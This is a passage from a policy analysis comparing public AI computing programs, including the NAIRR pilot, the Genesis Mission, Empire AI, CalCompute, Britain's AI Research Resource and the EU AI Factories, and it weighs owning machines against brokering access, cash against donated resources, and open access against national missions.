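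| Empire AI (New York) | Legislature's approval, April 2024 | More than $500 million, public and private (August 2026) | Alpha, 96 chips (2024); Beta, 11 times Alpha's training capacity (2026) | Researchers at member institutions | Beta running since August 2026; permanent center due by the end of 2027 |
| CalCompute (California) | State law SB 53, September 2025 | None (May 2026) | None | Undecided | Plan due on 1 January 2027 |
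| AI Research Resource (Britain) | Government program | About £350 million by 2030 for two machines; £750 million for a new one (July 2026) | 5,448 Nvidia GH200s and 1,024 Intel Max 1550s (April 2026) | UK researchers, small and medium-sized companies, public bodies | Running since July 2025; new machine due from 2028 |
| AI Factories (EU) | EU regulation of 2021, since amended | EU and national funds; up to €10 billion of public money for larger "gigafactories" (July 2026) | About 25,000 AI processors at the largest sites | European researchers, companies and public bodies | 19 in progress, opening in stages during 2026 |

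### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, aiming to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The order made Energy Secretary Chris Wright responsible for a platform that includes the national laboratories' supercomputers, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and gave Michael Kratsios at the White House "general leadership". Another president could revoke the order, as Trump revoked Biden's order on the NAIRR pilot, but the department would still own its supercomputers.

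Researchers outside the national laboratories usually join the Genesis Mission by winning an award to work on one of 33 national challenges in fields such as energy, security, health and space. Idaho National Laboratory, for example, leads 32 partners who will apply AI to nuclear power, from plant design to daily operation. The first awards, $320 million in December 2025, went largely to national laboratories (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, 2025). The next round was more open. The department offered $293 million in March 2026 and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects it chose and laboratories lead 87, according to the Taiwanese outlet TechNews (*美國能源部 Genesis Mission 首批獲選 278 項計畫出爐*, 2026).

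Fewer than 6 percent of those submissions succeeded, although some may have been preliminary. The pilot's implied approval rate in April 2025 was about 58 percent, but the pilot gives only resources, while a Genesis award pays for the research itself. In October 2026 the Department of Energy picked 12 larger projects, listed in its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). They will share $159 million, according to *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026). That averages about $13 million each, nearly twice what the NAIRR operations center gets in a year.

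Genesis has new hardware too. The department and the chipmaker AMD co-invested in Lux, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* reported that funded projects should start using it in October 2026. Nvidia is helping Argonne National Laboratory build two more machines, Solstice and Equinox, according to GovCIO Media & Research. The department's American Science Cloud connects computers, data and experimental facilities across 17 laboratories, according to Oak Ridge.

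Genesis and the NAIRR mostly serve different people. A professor who needs 3,000 chip-hours for a class has no obvious place in Genesis, and the NAIRR pilot couldn't pay for a 32-partner nuclear project. Some spending helps both. In its statement on Genesis, NSF counted more than $80 million for scientific data infrastructure, probably the same awards that the NAIRR operations center will draw on. NSF also presented Genesis as building on the pilot, and the center's deputy director told UC San Diego Today that the center's work was aligned with Genesis.

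The two programs compete for computing resources. The pilot has relied on Energy Department machines such as Summit and Polaris, and time that the department reserves for its own challenges isn't available to NAIRR users. The programs also approach the same companies. The department reports $2.5 billion in tools and computing from its partners, 50 times what Nvidia and Microsoft together pledged to the pilot at its launch. A company that can support only one program may well pick Genesis, the one the president talks about. There is no clear case of this so far. Three cloud services were on pause in the pilot by September 2025, but that was two months before Genesis began.

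Competition for federal money is harder to judge. Tech Policy Press pointed out in spring 2026 that the agencies behind Genesis were facing large budget cuts. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads the mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. Congress funds the department and NSF through separate spending bills, so money for Genesis doesn't come directly out of the NAIRR. The risk to the NAIRR is mainly political, because an administration that already has a flagship program for AI in science has less reason to defend a smaller one at NSF.

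### New York and California

Empire AI is a consortium of New York universities and research institutes. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed it, and the legislature approved it in April 2024, according to *Empire AI is Essential Lifeline for Academic Research*, by a state university researcher in Empire Report New York. The state has committed up to $340 million in capital funding, according to CNYBJ. The consortium's first machine, Alpha, had only 96 chips. It opened in Buffalo in October 2024 with a gift from the Simons Foundation, a charity that supports science.

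Beta, a $40 million machine, followed in August 2026. More than 300 projects were waiting for it, compared with about 85 that Empire AI had reported under way before Beta opened. The queue suggests that New York's universities had plenty of work that their own computers couldn't handle, though it also means that some teams are still waiting.

Empire AI once expected to finish the permanent center in 2026 but now expects to finish it at the end of 2027. Researchers have been able to work on Alpha and Beta in the meantime, which is a good argument for building in stages.

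California has not yet built its public AI computing program, CalCompute. Legislators first included it in SB 1047, the 2024 AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and revived it in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law, in Counsel Stack's copy, requires "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform", within the University of California if possible. It assigns the design to a 14-member consortium, which must send the legislature a plan by 1 January 2027 and then dissolve.

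The UC CalCompute Coalition, a group that campaigns for the program, said in May 2026 that the consortium could not form without money from the legislature, which had provided none. In August, the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an official list of reports due, still had no filing date for the plan. Supporters are trying to raise private money through Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, so they can write the plan themselves.

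CalCompute is the clearest warning for supporters of S.4441, because the bill also creates a duty without funding it. But the NAIRR is in a stronger position because it already has staff, users and access to computers.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the closest foreign counterpart to the NAIRR, but the government paid for its machines. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, uses Nvidia chips, and Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, uses Intel chips. Applicants must do their projects in the UK. Newcomers can request up to 10,000 chip-hours, and small and medium-sized companies can request up to 20,000 to develop products. Both groups must use their hours within three months. A third route, for larger projects, offered between 50,000 and 150,000 hours until applications closed in January 2026.

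The AIRR also has the best evidence of results. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarizes the AIRR's first official evaluation, by the consultancy London Economics, which counted 414 projects at 43 universities. The vast majority of users who answered its survey thought the benefits were worth the effort of getting access, and about two-fifths of users credited the AIRR with new innovations, products or services.

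These are users' own judgments, and people given free computing time have reason to be positive about it. A companion report estimates that public spending on AI compute returns six pounds for every pound. Isambard-AI is little more than a year old, so much of that return must be a forecast.

The government has promised to make the AIRR 20 times larger by 2030, but progress was slow at first. Kanishka Narayan, then a science minister, told Parliament that both machines had the same number of chips in April 2026 as at the launch nine months earlier (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). A third machine, Zenith, was officially launched at Cambridge in June, but in August the university's user guide still described it as in early access and closed to ordinary projects.

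The European Union is working on a larger scale. EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and its member states share supercomputers, is setting up 19 AI Factories and 13 smaller "antennas". Startups and other small companies get free support. Some sites are new and others are still in preparation, so it is too early to tell whether the network has helped European research.

The EU also wants "gigafactories" for training the most advanced models. Under the regulation that permits them, published on EUR-Lex, each would have at least three to four times as many processors as the largest AI Factories, or about 75,000 to 100,000. Companies will lead these projects and should provide at least €20 billion, twice the maximum public share. Applications closed on 12 November 2026, and the EU expects to choose the winners by early 2027. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*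 reports that the sites should open within 18 months of signing contracts, so none will produce results before 2028.

### Owning machines or brokering access

A government that owns a machine can decide who uses it. DSIT, the British ministry that planned the new £750 million supercomputer, intended to keep control of the access rules even though another organization would host it. For example, DSIT could require the host to reserve a tenth of the computing time for safety research. NSF can set such rules for the NAIRR's machines only as far as their owners agree.

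Ownership can also save money if the machine stays busy. Isambard-AI cost £225 million, or about $300 million (Olson, 2026, *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*). Running nonstop, its 5,448 chips would supply about 48 million chip-hours a year. Renting those hours at $2 each would cost as much as the machine after about three years, or about four and a half years if the chips were busy 70 percent of the time. Electricity and staff costs would make the break-even point later still.

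Isambard-AI gives Britain an impressive amount of compute for a country with about a fifth of the US population. Each of its GH200s contains a chip of the same generation as an H100, so the two can fairly be compared. The main federally supported machines in the NAIRR pilot have 1,360 H100s, a quarter of the number of GH200s in Isambard-AI, and pilot users have to share them with other scientists.

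Olson also argues that owning a supercomputer makes a country less dependent on foreign AI. In June 2026 the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's advanced models, and a country with its own supercomputer can at least develop substitutes. This matters less to the United States, whose companies make the models. European countries that own their machines still depend partly on American companies, since Britain's flagship supercomputer uses Nvidia chips and the EU has letters of intent with three American chip designers for its gigafactories.

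Brokering access is faster than building computers. NSF opened the pilot in 86 days because the computers already existed. London Economics called the speed of the AIRR's set-up "remarkable", but only compared with government projects that normally take several years. New York's permanent center will open at least a year late, and California hasn't started.

A broker can also offer more variety than an owner and replace old equipment more easily. A biologist whose program runs badly on one of the NAIRR's machines can ask for another. An owner has to keep using the machines it bought as newer ones overtake them. In the year to November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking of supercomputers, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. Neither got slower, but researchers who compete with the best-equipped laboratories will eventually need newer machines.

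Governments that own AI computers have also begun to arrange access to computers run by others. Britain opened a call for cloud access in July 2026, according to an update to *AI Research Resource* (2026). For the gigafactories, the EU and its member states plan to jointly buy computing time from a company-run site, according to a text from the Council of the EU. Public ownership works well for machines that cost a few hundred million pounds, but the EU evidently found it too expensive at the largest scale.

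Even in Britain, the consultancy Technopolis estimates, national programs meet only about 15 percent of the demand for advanced AI compute and supply just under a third of the computing power academics use. Its survey probably overrepresented users of national machines, so the true shares may be lower. Most British researchers still depend on local clusters or commercial clouds, and a broker could help them find capacity there.

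The NAIRR also depends on public ownership, since federal money paid for most of its machines. A broker can spread that capacity more fairly and waste less of it, but the NAIRR's future size depends more on NSF's construction budget and how much computing the Energy Department shares than on how well the operations center performs.

### Cash or donated resources

Governments face this choice when they assemble a program and again when they support its users.

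Donations can give a public computing program more than its budget would allow, and quickly. AMD's co-investment helped the Energy Department bring Lux online in less than a year. But the $2.5 billion from Genesis partners is hard to compare with cash. If the companies valued their tools at list price, the department could probably have bought the same things for less. It also might not have chosen all of them. New York paid for Beta, so its universities can keep using the machine whatever Nvidia does next.

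Philanthropy can avoid part of this problem. The Simons Foundation doesn't sell computing, so its gift for Alpha created no commercial tie for the researchers who use it. The NAIRR has relied much more on donations from companies that hope to sell their products to universities.

The NAIRR and the AIRR give users computing time, and Genesis also gives them research money. Computing time costs little to administer, and agencies can be sure that recipients use it for computing. It also suits people who already have a salary and a problem to work on. A British newcomer gets 10,000 hours, equal to running four chips for three and a half months, which is useful for a small project.

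Genesis can also help researchers who have no other grant, but it reaches far fewer teams because its 12 larger projects get about $13 million each. A reasonable compromise would be to add a small cash grant to each large NAIRR allocation, which NSF already has the power to do.

### Open access or national missions

Supporters of missions can argue that scarce machines should go where they will do the most good. A team working on a defined problem can also combine computing with data and laboratory equipment, and outsiders can check whether it succeeded. Brookhaven National Laboratory's grid project, for instance, aims to simulate up to a billion power grid scenarios in 24 hours. It should be clear in a year or two whether the project can do this, whereas the NAIRR has no comparable target.

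The weakness of missions is that officials have to guess where AI will be useful. Technopolis looked at five years of research papers and found that references to AI grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200 percent. Those fields probably started from a low level, but a program built around energy, security, health and space would have missed them. An open program can support a historian, or a safety researcher whose idea fits none of the 33 challenges.

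Critics also expect missions to favor institutions that are already strong. BISI warned in *The Genesis Mission and the Future of AI-Enabled Research* that early gains would probably widen the gap between large and small research organizations. The July awards are mildly encouraging because universities lead most of the projects and the teams come from all 50 states. But a small college can be one of 32 partners without getting much money or computing time. The first year's requests showed that the NAIRR pilot has the same problem despite its open access.

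Britain is trying to do both on the same machines. The AIRR had enough capacity for its users during the period that London Economics studied, though the evaluators saw signs that capacity was already limiting demand. Since then, Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund, has begun to offer computing time to the startups it supports. If Britain adds missions faster than machines, ordinary researchers will wait longer. NAIRR users could also wait longer if the Energy Department needs more of its supercomputers for Genesis.
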